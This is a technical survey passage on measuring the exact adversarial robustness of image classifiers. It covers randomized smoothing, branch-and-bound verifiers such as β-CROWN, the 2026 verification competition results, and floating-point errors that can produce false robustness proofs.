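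It is certain which of two networks is more robust on a test set only if one network's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack reduces the AD-CERT teacher's accuracy to 93.83%, while the student's certified accuracy is 93.98%, so the student is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, which is higher than AD-CERT's 36.69% accuracy under attack. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed so that no output changes by more than the largest change to any pixel. An image is therefore robust whenever its margin exceeds 2ε. SortNet's ordinary accuracy, 54.84%, is also slightly higher than AD-CERT's.

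The teachers can't be ranked against their students by robustness on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the AD-CERT teacher has 41.99% accuracy under attack, which is only an upper bound on its adversarial accuracy, so it could be several points more robust than its student or much less robust.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates without analysing the network's layers, but they apply to a smoothed classifier g instead of the base classifier f from which it is built. Any classifier can serve as f. For a given image, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel.

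Suppose that f chooses the true class with probability p > ½ when the noise is centred on x. Moving x a short distance changes the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so p can't drop suddenly. It drops fastest if the region where f chooses the true class ends at a flat boundary and x moves straight towards it. In that case, a move of ℓ2 length r reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability stays above ½ as long as

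r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the smoothed classifier keeps its prediction for every perturbation of ℓ2 length below 0.32.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it from random draws. If f predicts the true class in all of 1,000 draws, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 0.62. If it does so in all of 100,000 draws, the radius is 0.95. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of false certificates on a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten. A correct deterministic verifier gives none.

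A certificate for the smoothed classifier g does not cover the base classifier f. If f misclassifies the points in an extremely thin layer that passes close to every test image, its adversarial accuracy is zero. Random noise almost never lands in that layer, however, so g can still have a high certified accuracy. The certified accuracy of g is therefore not a lower bound on the adversarial accuracy of f, and combining it with the upper bound from an attack on f does not bracket the adversarial accuracy of either classifier. Both bounds have to be for g, and each prediction of g requires many runs of f.

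*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* notes that smoothing works best for ℓ2 perturbations. Geometry explains part of this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie √3072 · ε, or about 55ε, from its centre in ℓ2 distance. A certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. With σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous draws give a radius little more than half that. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder for f to classify.

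## Complete verification since 2021: how close current measurements come to exact

The mixed-integer method solves a linear program at every node of its search tree, which takes too long on most networks larger than those measured in 2018. Since about 2021, the fastest complete verifiers have kept the search tree but replaced the linear programs with bound propagation on a graphics processor. One of these verifiers was recently run on 60,000 images across six networks and reached a definite answer for 95% of them. On one of the networks, the unresolved images leave adversarial accuracy uncertain by 14 percentage points.

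### Bounds for hundreds of subproblems at once

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) explains the change. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers called a commercial solver at each node to get the best bound that the triangle relaxation allows. Such solvers usually treat a convolution as a general linear operation, ignoring the fact that it applies the same few weights all over the image.

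De Palma and colleagues instead solved a dual problem, improving the bound step by step. Each step uses much the same operations as running the network forwards and backwards, which graphics processors do quickly. The subproblems in a search tree share weights and differ only in which units are fixed, so one processor can bound several hundred of them together. Their verifier cut average verification times by a factor of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers.

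The verifier must also choose what to split. Halving the range of an input works well for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. But an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bound. Earlier work had already found that splitting on whether a unit is on or off works better for convolutional networks with around a thousand units.

### One cycle of β-CROWN

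β-CROWN is the branch-and-bound procedure inside α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual verification competition in both 2025 and 2026. The small network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs range from −1 to 1, is enough to show a cycle:

1. Attack. PGD looks for a counterexample. It fails here, because the smallest margin is 0.5.
2. Bound. Replacing each ReLU(z) by its upper line, z/2 + 1, gives a margin of at least 0.5 − x₁. This is −0.5 at x₁ = 1, so there is no proof yet.
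3. Choose a unit. One of the points where the bound is lowest is (1, −1). The first unit's input is 0 there, and its line gives 1 instead of the true output 0. The second unit's line is exact at that point, so the verifier picks the first unit.
4. Split. One subproblem has the first unit off, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The other has it on, with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.
5. Bound again. With the unit off, the margin is at least 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, which never falls below 0.5, so this branch is closed. With the unit on, the bound is 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is −0.5 at (1, 1). The verifier splits this branch on the second unit, and both parts then have a bound of 0.5.

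The tree has the same five nodes as the mixed-integer search, but no node needed a linear program.

Step 5 took each minimum over the whole square, including inputs that the split had ruled out. This did no harm here, but in other cases it makes the bound useless. One example is the toy margin 0.5 + ReLU(t) − t, where t is the average of two pixels that each range from −1 to 1. On the branch with t ≤ 0, the margin is 0.5 − t, which is at least 0.5, but over the whole square 0.5 − t falls to −0.5 at t = 1. The quick formula for minimising a linear function treats each pixel separately, so it can't include the constraint t ≤ 0.

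β-CROWN therefore adds the constraint to the function itself. On this branch t is never positive, so adding βt for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the value:

margin ≥ 0.5 − t + βt.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is 0.5 − |1 − β|. This is −0.5 with β = 0, 0.1 with β = 0.6, and 0.5, the exact minimum, with β = 1. A value that is too large, such as β = 2, gives −0.5 again, which is a valid bound but no better than the one from β = 0. A good slope α would have proved this example without a split, so the example shows only what the multiplier does. Each split adds one multiplier, and the verifier tunes the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps.

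The multipliers also handle splits that contradict each other. If no input satisfies all the constraints on a branch, suitable multipliers can raise the bound without limit, which closes the branch. If every unit on a branch is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum. The search can therefore be complete even though each bound comes from a relaxation.

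### Choosing units and adding cuts

A split that doesn't improve the bound leaves two problems as hard as the original, so the size of the tree depends heavily on which units the verifier splits. Older rules choose the unit with the widest input range or estimate how much each split would improve the bound on average. De Palma and colleagues combine a quickly computed score for each unit with fast dual bounds. Their rule did about as well as one that a separate network learned through long training.

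Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that the choice should depend on where the proof failed. Their method takes the input at which the linear bound is lowest. This input is always a corner of the box, where each pixel has its lowest permitted value if its coefficient is positive and its highest if negative. If the real network misclassifies that input, the search ends. Otherwise, the method looks for the units whose relaxation is most wrong there, as in step 3 above.

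In one example, two units have the same weight in the output. Unit A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and unit B's from −4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split A. Suppose A's input is 8 and B's is 0 at the point of failure. A's upper line gives 9 when the true output is 8, while B's gives 2 when the true output is 0, so splitting B removes twice as much error.

The example shows what is wrong with choosing by width, but a simpler rule that compares the largest possible errors, 1.8 for A and 2 for B, would also have picked B without looking at any particular input. The point of failure changes the choice if, for instance, B's input there is 3, because B's error is then only 0.5 and A is the better choice. Li and colleagues built their rule into α,β-CROWN and report smaller trees and shorter running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

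Cutting planes improve the bounds in another way. Suppose the verifier has closed a branch in which unit 5 is off and unit 8 is on. Any remaining counterexample must then avoid this combination, which gives the inequality

a₈ ≤ a₅,

where a₅ and a₈ are 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A relaxed solution with a₅ = 0.3 and a₈ = 0.8 violates the inequality, so adding it can raise the bound. Some real inputs violate it too, but the verifier has already proved those safe.

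A cut helps only if it also applies elsewhere in the tree. If the closed branch had also fixed unit 3, the other branches would already differ from it in at least one of the three units, so an inequality on all three would rule out nothing new. But if the proof works without fixing unit 3, the inequality on the other two units also applies to branches where unit 3 has the opposite state. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN gets its cuts from two extensions, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks.

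### Six certified networks under a 1,000-second limit

The best recent evidence on how close these methods come to exact values is the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed for the 2026 competition. He used MTL-IBP, a certified-training method, to train six convolutional networks with the CNN-7 architecture or a wider version of it. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

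The last column of the table below gives a calculated range, from the certified accuracy to that accuracy plus the share of images that timed out.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Timeouts | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 658 | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 1,433 | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 134 | 35.49–36.83% |
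| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 132 | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 236 | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 401 | 28.35–32.36% |

Ladner and colleagues list certified accuracy and timeouts separately but don't say outright that certified accuracy excludes timeouts. The ranges are based on the assumption that it does, which is the term's normal meaning.

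None of the six values is exact. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 images timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these images alone used about 830 hours, or almost five weeks on one machine.

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the ranges don't show which network is more robust. The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but its upper bound is higher. If the same share of unresolved images were robust in both networks, the wider one would be ahead whenever that share exceeded 74%. In the five MNIST networks with exact values, between 58% and 89% of the images left undecided by PGD and the earlier certificate turned out to be robust. Since 74% falls within that range, the MNIST results don't settle the question either.

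The ranges at 8/255 also overlap, but the narrower network is probably more robust. The wider one could be more robust only if at least 90 of its 132 unresolved images were robust and at most 42 of the narrower network's 134 were. On TinyImageNet, the wider network is probably more robust, because it has 54 more images proved robust and more unresolved images that could also be robust.

The ranges are wider than those Tjeng and colleagues obtained for CIFAR-10 with a mixed-integer solver, which were 49.80–50.16% at ε = 2/255 and 22.40–22.71% at 8/255. But those networks had ordinary accuracies of only 61% and 27%. The new networks are far more accurate, and even the lower bounds on their adversarial accuracy are well above the older networks' upper bounds. At least on these networks, better verifiers have made it possible to measure more accurate classifiers, without making the measurements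 more precise.

More computing time or stronger attacks could narrow the ranges. Ladner and colleagues report no separate AutoAttack results for the six networks. If AutoAttack found adversarial examples for some of the images on which α,β-CROWN timed out, the upper ends of the ranges would fall without any new proofs.

### How the 2026 tools did on the hardest images

Kaulen selected 60 of these images for the competition, ten for each network. In his own earlier runs, α,β-CROWN settled 12 of them within ten seconds, 12 in 10 to 100 seconds and 18 in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timed out on the remaining 18. The competition allowed six hours for the whole set, an average of six minutes per image.

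| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

α,β-CROWN had settled 42 of the images in Kaulen's runs but solved only 38 in the competition, where it had less time and possibly different hardware. Its total would therefore be possible even if it solved none of the 18 earlier timeouts. The competition result gives no reason to think that the ranges in the previous table could now be much narrower.

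SuperSimple is a basic tool that Kaulen entered as a baseline. It runs PGD, then bound propagation with tuned slopes, and never splits. It found as many counterexamples as the two best tools but proved nothing, so bound propagation alone, as configured in SuperSimple, could not produce any of α,β-CROWN's 27 proofs.

If all three tools found the same 11 counterexamples, every image that withstood PGD and that α,β-CROWN then resolved was robust. This suggests that many of the unresolved images are robust too, which would put the true accuracies closer to the upper ends of the ranges. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and the counterexamples that PGD can't find may also be the ones that take a complete verifier longest to find.

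Results on this benchmark can't be compared directly with 2025 because it was new in 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won that year's contest, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The overall scores can't be compared between years either, because a tool's score on each benchmark is a percentage of the best tool's points that year, and the number of regular benchmarks rose from 16 to 24.

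Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, came second overall with 2,279 points, behind α,β-CROWN, which had 2,344. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. It combines known techniques, such as slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

### Why a solve rate is not an accuracy

α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems in both the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 classes, and a benchmark on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100 it produced 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples, while on traffic signs it produced 36 counterexamples and no proofs. Because the solve rate counts both kinds of answer, it measures how well the verifier did, not how robust the networks are.

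Counting only the proofs doesn't give certified accuracy either, because benchmark proposers choose the images. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that basic bound propagation could prove robust. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to expose false proofs. They used a similar filter for TinyImageNet. The filters evidently worked, since SuperSimple proved none of the 400 problems in the two benchmarks. It solved 149 of 150 problems in a benchmark of malware images that had no such filter.

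To recover certified accuracy, one would need to know how many images the filter removed. Let e be the share of the test set that the easy method proves, r the share from which the benchmark draws its images, and q the share of those images that the verifier proves. Then

certified accuracy = e + r · q.

In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, q, the fraction of problems proved robust, is 127/200, or 63.5%. If q applies to r = 30% of the test set, certified accuracy is about 29% when the easy method proves 10% of the test set and about 59% when it proves 40%. The 200 problems come from two networks, with 100 images each, so the calculation also needs a separate q for each network. Each q would have a standard error of almost five percentage points.

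The results for three image benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team are as follows:

| Benchmark | Networks | Problems | Best confirmed result | Unresolved by that tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 200 | 127 proofs, 33 counterexamples | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 200 | 139 proofs, 39 counterexamples | 22 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 200 | 123 proofs | 77 |

For the vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others, the table gives α,β-CROWN's second-best result because the best one, from a tool called ACT, can't be treated as confirmed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed images on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, so few counterexamples, if any, were left to expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark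 may not reveal such errors. ACT also returned ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

These transformers are also much smaller than the ones in common use. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classify around 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The radius is only 1/255. Even so, 77 problems remained unresolved after 100 seconds each.

Totals across many benchmarks are even harder to interpret. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular part of the 2026 competition, or 94%, but almost a third of these problems concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. Another benchmark consists of existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units. The rewriting can change how many problems a verifier solves even though the networks' adversarial accuracy stays the same. α,β-CROWN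 and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in that benchmark, while SuperSimple solved 52.

### Changing only a few pixels

Complete verification comes much closer to exact values for ℓ0 perturbations, in which the attacker may change only a few pixels but can give each one any permitted value. Here ε is the number of pixels the attacker may change. When ε is 5, a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of pixels to change.

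*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) handles these sets without listing them all. For a linear function, the worst choice is the ε pixels that could each lower the function most by themselves, and the total decrease is the sum of their individual decreases. The verifier applies this rule to the linear bounds of a network. If the resulting bound is negative, the verifier splits the problem by which pixels change.

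Suppose a linear lower bound on the margin is 8.5 at the original image. Four pixels can lower it by at most 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the attacker may change two of them. The worst pair lowers the bound to 8.5 − 9 = −0.5, so there is no proof. The verifier then considers each pixel in turn as one of the two that change:

- If the fourth pixel changes, the worst partner is the first, and the bound is 8.5 − 1 − 5 = 2.5.
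- If the third pixel changes, the worst partner is again the first, and the bound is 8.5 − 3 − 5 = 0.5.

Both cases are closed, so only one of the six pairs remains, the first and second pixels. In a network, restricting the pixels also tightens the bounds on the hidden units, which may close that case too. If not, the verifier uses Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer program for those two pixels.

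Splitting off one pixel at a time creates hundreds of new cases at each step, so FocusBranch can also work with groups. It uses covering designs, which are collections of groups chosen so that every small set of pixels lies inside at least one group. For example, the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, so proving the three groups safe also proves every pair safe. Before the search starts, the verifier tests a sample of groups to estimate how often groups of each size can be proved safe and how long that takes, then picks the plan with the shortest expected time.

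Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, 11 of them on 100 images each. They first ran an attack and removed the images for which it found adversarial examples, then gave the verifier 30 minutes for each remaining image. If the verifier proves them all robust, the adversarial accuracy on the sample is known exactly. This happened for 19 of the 46 combinations of network and ε, including 11 of the 13 networks at ε = 3 pixels.

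The next table gives the adversarial accuracy of five networks as a percentage of their 100 images. A single number is exact for those images, and a range means that some candidates remained unresolved. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Network | Ordinary | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional (bcv2) | 94 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 55–62 |
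| MNIST, fully connected (afc4) | 99 | 89 | 85 | 70–73 | 49–61 |
| MNIST, fully connected (bfc1) | 99 | 91 | 81–82 | 47–68 | 13–59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional (bcv6) | 83 | 66 | 58 | 34–49 | 18–45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional (bcv7) | 86 | 68 | 54–60 | 32–54 | 4–47 |

The ranges widen quickly as more pixels are allowed to change. At six pixels, the range for bfc1 is 46 points wide, and certified accuracy alone would make the network look fragile when it may not be. Among these five networks, bcv2 has the lowest ordinary accuracy on MNIST but the narrowest range at six pixels.

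At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 candidates, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. Part of this lead comes from processing many cases together on a graphics processor, which the earlier tool can't do. Combining pixel-by-pixel and group splitting also helps. On one network with 70 candidates at five pixels, the full method proved 61, compared with 49 for pixel-by-pixel splitting alone and 56 for group splitting alone.

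The samples are too small to estimate accuracy on new images precisely. An exact value of 84% on 100 images has a standard error of almost four percentage points. For colour photographs, Deng and colleagues used an even smaller sample of ten CIFAR-10 images. They considered changes to three pixels, which alter nine inputs because each pixel has three colour values. The network's adversarial accuracy on these images was 40% or 50%.

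### Classifiers without a useful bracket

If an attack succeeds on every test image, the exact adversarial accuracy is zero and no verifier is needed. Many networks trained without a defence come close to this at the usual perturbation radii. Exact accuracy is difficult to measure for networks that withstand attacks but whose training did not make them easy to verify.

The gap between upper and lower bounds on exact adversarial accuracy is clearest for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the standard examples of robust image classifiers. Leaderboards rank them by accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, which is only an upper bound, and complete verifiers proved almost no images robust for the two teacher networks in the recent work on distillation. For networks like these, the bounds are too far apart to be useful.

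The same is true of the usual ImageNet classifiers, including full-size residual networks and vision transformers, when they are trained to resist attacks but without certified training. The competition includes one well-known ImageNet network, VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. But some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, and 18 are far too few to give an accuracy for the whole test set. The larger CIFAR-100 network in the competition is almost identical to the widely used ResNet-18, but its developers trained it with the same kind of bounds that verifiers use, so its results don't apply to an ordinary ResNet-18.

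## Numerical errors: when a figure called exact is wrong

A proof of robustness usually treats the network as a function of real numbers. But computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation, and most verifiers use it too. The reported adversarial accuracy can therefore be wrong even if the verifier didn't time out on any image, because rounding in the verifier may have produced a false proof or because the network in use computes slightly different scores from the one in the proof.

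### The order of additions

Unlike the sum of real numbers, a floating-point sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Double precision, the 64-bit format, holds 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can store only even whole numbers. The computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1.

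Single precision, the 32-bit format common in neural networks, holds only 24 significant binary digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 instead of the correct 1, which double precision gives.

The rounding errors in a network are normally tiny, because single-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart. But each unit may add up hundreds of terms, and later layers pass on the errors of earlier ones. The errors also depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and the software library. When many additions run in parallel, the order can change between runs, so the same network can give the same image slightly different scores.

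### Three sources of error

Mixed-integer solvers accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance. For example, the constraint y ≤ u·a is meant to force a ReLU's output y to zero when the unit is off (a = 0). If the solver treats a = 0.00001 as 0, the output can still reach 0.00002 with u = 2, or 0.01 with a needlessly loose bound of u = 1,000. This error can create a false counterexample, but running the network on it will reveal the mistake. A tolerance in the solver's lower bound is more dangerous, because a bound that is slightly too high can produce a false proof.

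Rounding inside the verifier can also make bounds invalid. Interval arithmetic avoids this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the addition gives the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and the subtraction gives 0 to 2, which contains the true value of 1. With ordinary rounding, both limits would be 0, which excludes the true value.

The third source of error is a difference between the verified network and the deployed one. For example, verifiers often merge consecutive layers to save time, while the deployed program computes them separately. The two versions are equal in real arithmetic but can round differently.

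### False proofs from a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier used for the first exact MNIST measurements. They trained one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network with Xiao and colleagues' method, and for each network they picked 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They then adjusted each image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.

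For each image, they searched the ball for a misclassified input under five ways of computing the network's convolutions, all available in PyTorch. They found a misclassified input in 82 of 320 cases.

| How the software computes convolutions | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
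| Graphics processor, standard library method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the 82 cases. Every row of a column used the same weights, so whether a proof held depended partly on a software setting that robustness papers rarely mention.

Jia and Rinard chose inputs at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these numbers are not error rates for ordinary test images. They also stored pixels as 32-bit numbers, which allow much finer differences than the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

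CROWN, the incomplete bound-propagation verifier that α-CROWN extends, did better on the same MNIST images. It proved 29 of the 32 original images robust and wrongly certified none of the altered ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything about images so close to failing.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are valid for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. They call it practically sound if its bounds are valid for the outputs of the deployed network. If those outputs vary from run to run, the bounds must cover every output with nonzero probability.

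A verifier that is sound in theory can be unsound in practice. If it computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right, it gets the correct interval, which contains only 1. A deployed program that adds the 1 before subtracting 2⁵³ outputs 0, which is outside that interval. Computing the real-number answer more precisely wouldn't help, because the verifier's answer is already exact.

Interval arithmetic can bound the deployed result if the verifier knows which orders of addition give the smallest and largest totals. Finding these orders may be hard, since there are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was practically sound when the order can vary at random.

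Jia and Rinard discuss two ways to repair complete verifiers. An exact solver would use fractions instead of rounded decimals, but it would probably be too slow, and its proofs would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. A conservative solver would round every bound in the safe direction, which takes less computation. It would still have to model how the deployed software works, and switching to the Winograd method or a lower-precision chip could invalidate its proofs.

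### How far an accuracy figure could move

Numerical errors probably have very little effect on an ordinary network's adversarial accuracy, because an error can change the verdict only for images whose smallest margin is close to zero. In the 82 cases that Jia and Rinard found, the margin the software computed at the verifier's worst input was at most 0.00032.

Suppose the smallest margins of 10,000 test images are spread evenly between −5 and 15, or 500 images per unit of margin. The expected number of images within 0.00032 of zero would be about 0.3, so errors of that size would most likely not change the accuracy. If the errors reached 0.01, about ten images could be counted wrongly, which would change the accuracy by up to about 0.1 percentage points.

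Lower precision could matter more. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which some AI chips use, keeps only eight significant binary digits and can round a score near 10 by about 0.03. In the same example, an error of that size puts about 30 images at risk, or 0.3 percentage points, not counting errors from earlier layers.

The even spread is an assumption. Robust training may leave many images with margins just above zero, since little in the training pushes them higher once the attack fails. Jia and Rinard don't report how many unaltered test images have margins this small, or how adversarial accuracy on a whole test set changes from one implementation to another. Rounding or a change in the weights might explain the six-image difference between the two published values for one exactly measured MNIST network.

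Errors are more likely to make an exact figure too high than too low, because false proofs of robustness are harder to detect than false counterexamples. If all 438 adversarial examples for the network with 95.62% adversarial accuracy work on a given implementation, the adversarial accuracy of that implementation is at most 95.62%, and it could be lower if some of the proofs are false.

One precaution is to require a smallest margin of at least, say, 0.001 instead of just above zero. Jia and Rinard warn that this buffer guarantees nothing, because nobody has proved that the numerical error stays below it. That is a good objection to using a buffer for a safety guarantee, but a buffer is still a useful test when measuring accuracy, because if the number of proofs hardly changes, rounding errors smaller than the buffer can have little effect on the result.

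None of this applies to a network from an untrusted source, because Jia and Rinard, as well as Szász and colleagues, showed that someone can build a network to mislead verifiers.

### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as right. Suppose that ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.0001 and the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.10005. A proof of robustness is correct, but a tool that submits this example also gets credit because the tolerance enlarges the ball.

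In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore allowed no tolerance on the input. They ignored the scores that tools submitted and ran each input through one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. If the resulting scores violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct and any tool that had reported a proof was wrong.

A separate category covers counterexamples with exactly valid inputs whose scores violate the property only if the check allows an error of up to 10⁻⁴. For example, a tool running on a graphics processor might compute a margin of −0.00003 where the reference program computes +0.00002. The counterexample could be genuine, so it earns full points. But another tool that claimed to prove the property isn't penalised, because the difference could also be a rounding error.

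Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so another version might classify a borderline example differently. For an accuracy figure, it seems safest to count an image as unresolved if its only counterexample is borderline.

With a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer, a tool that guesses gains on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time, assuming every wrong answer is detected. But a false proof earns 10 points if no other tool finds a valid counterexample. If only one false proof in ten were detected, guessing "robust" would gain points on average even if 60% of the guesses were wrong.

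### Benchmarks with known answers

SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench contain problems whose answers their designers know in advance. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned them into ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proof. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 problems in 2026.

SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 problems on two networks. Some contain planted counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find, so a tool that treats a failed attack as evidence of robustness will give wrong answers. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD for its counterexamples, found none. Vibecheck found 39, and α,β-CROWN found 45. But α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer, and the penalty dropped it to second place, behind Vibecheck.

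Across the regular benchmarks, the organisers recorded wrong answers for eight of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Where the wrong answers occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | sentence classifiers (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
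| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | distribution shifts (7), aircraft networks (3) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox sometimes reports a proof based on sampling and optimisation, which its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the other errors, so it is unclear whether rounding caused any of them.

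α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer in 3,165 would mean wrong answers on about three images in a test set of 10,000. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single error and leaves out any false proof that no tool exposed. The five tools with no recorded errors, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, may also have made errors that went unnoticed.

Ladner and colleagues plan to look into scoring tools directly against known answers where these exist. A longer-term goal is to require every tool to write out its proofs of robustness so that a separate program can check them.

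### Binarized networks

Rounding is not a problem if the network computes with whole numbers. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) verifies networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden units output 0 or 1. Each hidden unit adds whole numbers and compares the total with a threshold, so the order of the additions does not affect the result.

For example, a unit might output 1 if x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, where each input is 0 or 1. Since −x₂ equals (not x₂) − 1, this is the same as

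x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2,

which means that at least two of the three statements must be true.

The pixels need to take discrete values too, so the network first rounds each pixel to a multiple of a step size s. Jia and Rinard suggest s = 2ε for adversarial training. With ε = 0.1 and s = 0.2, an attacker can move a pixel at 0.53 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.63, but the network rounds the result to either 0.4 or 0.6, so the attacker has only two options for that pixel.

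The whole robustness question is then a logical formula, and a SAT solver can search for an assignment that satisfies it, which would give an adversarial example. The solver sets one variable at a time and works out what follows. For instance, if the unit above must output 1 and x₁ is 0, then x₂ must be 0 and x₃ must be 1. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of choices that caused it.

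Standard SAT solvers need many extra variables and clauses to express "at least two of these". Jia and Rinard modified the solver MiniSat to keep a running count for each such constraint instead, which made it more than 100 times faster.

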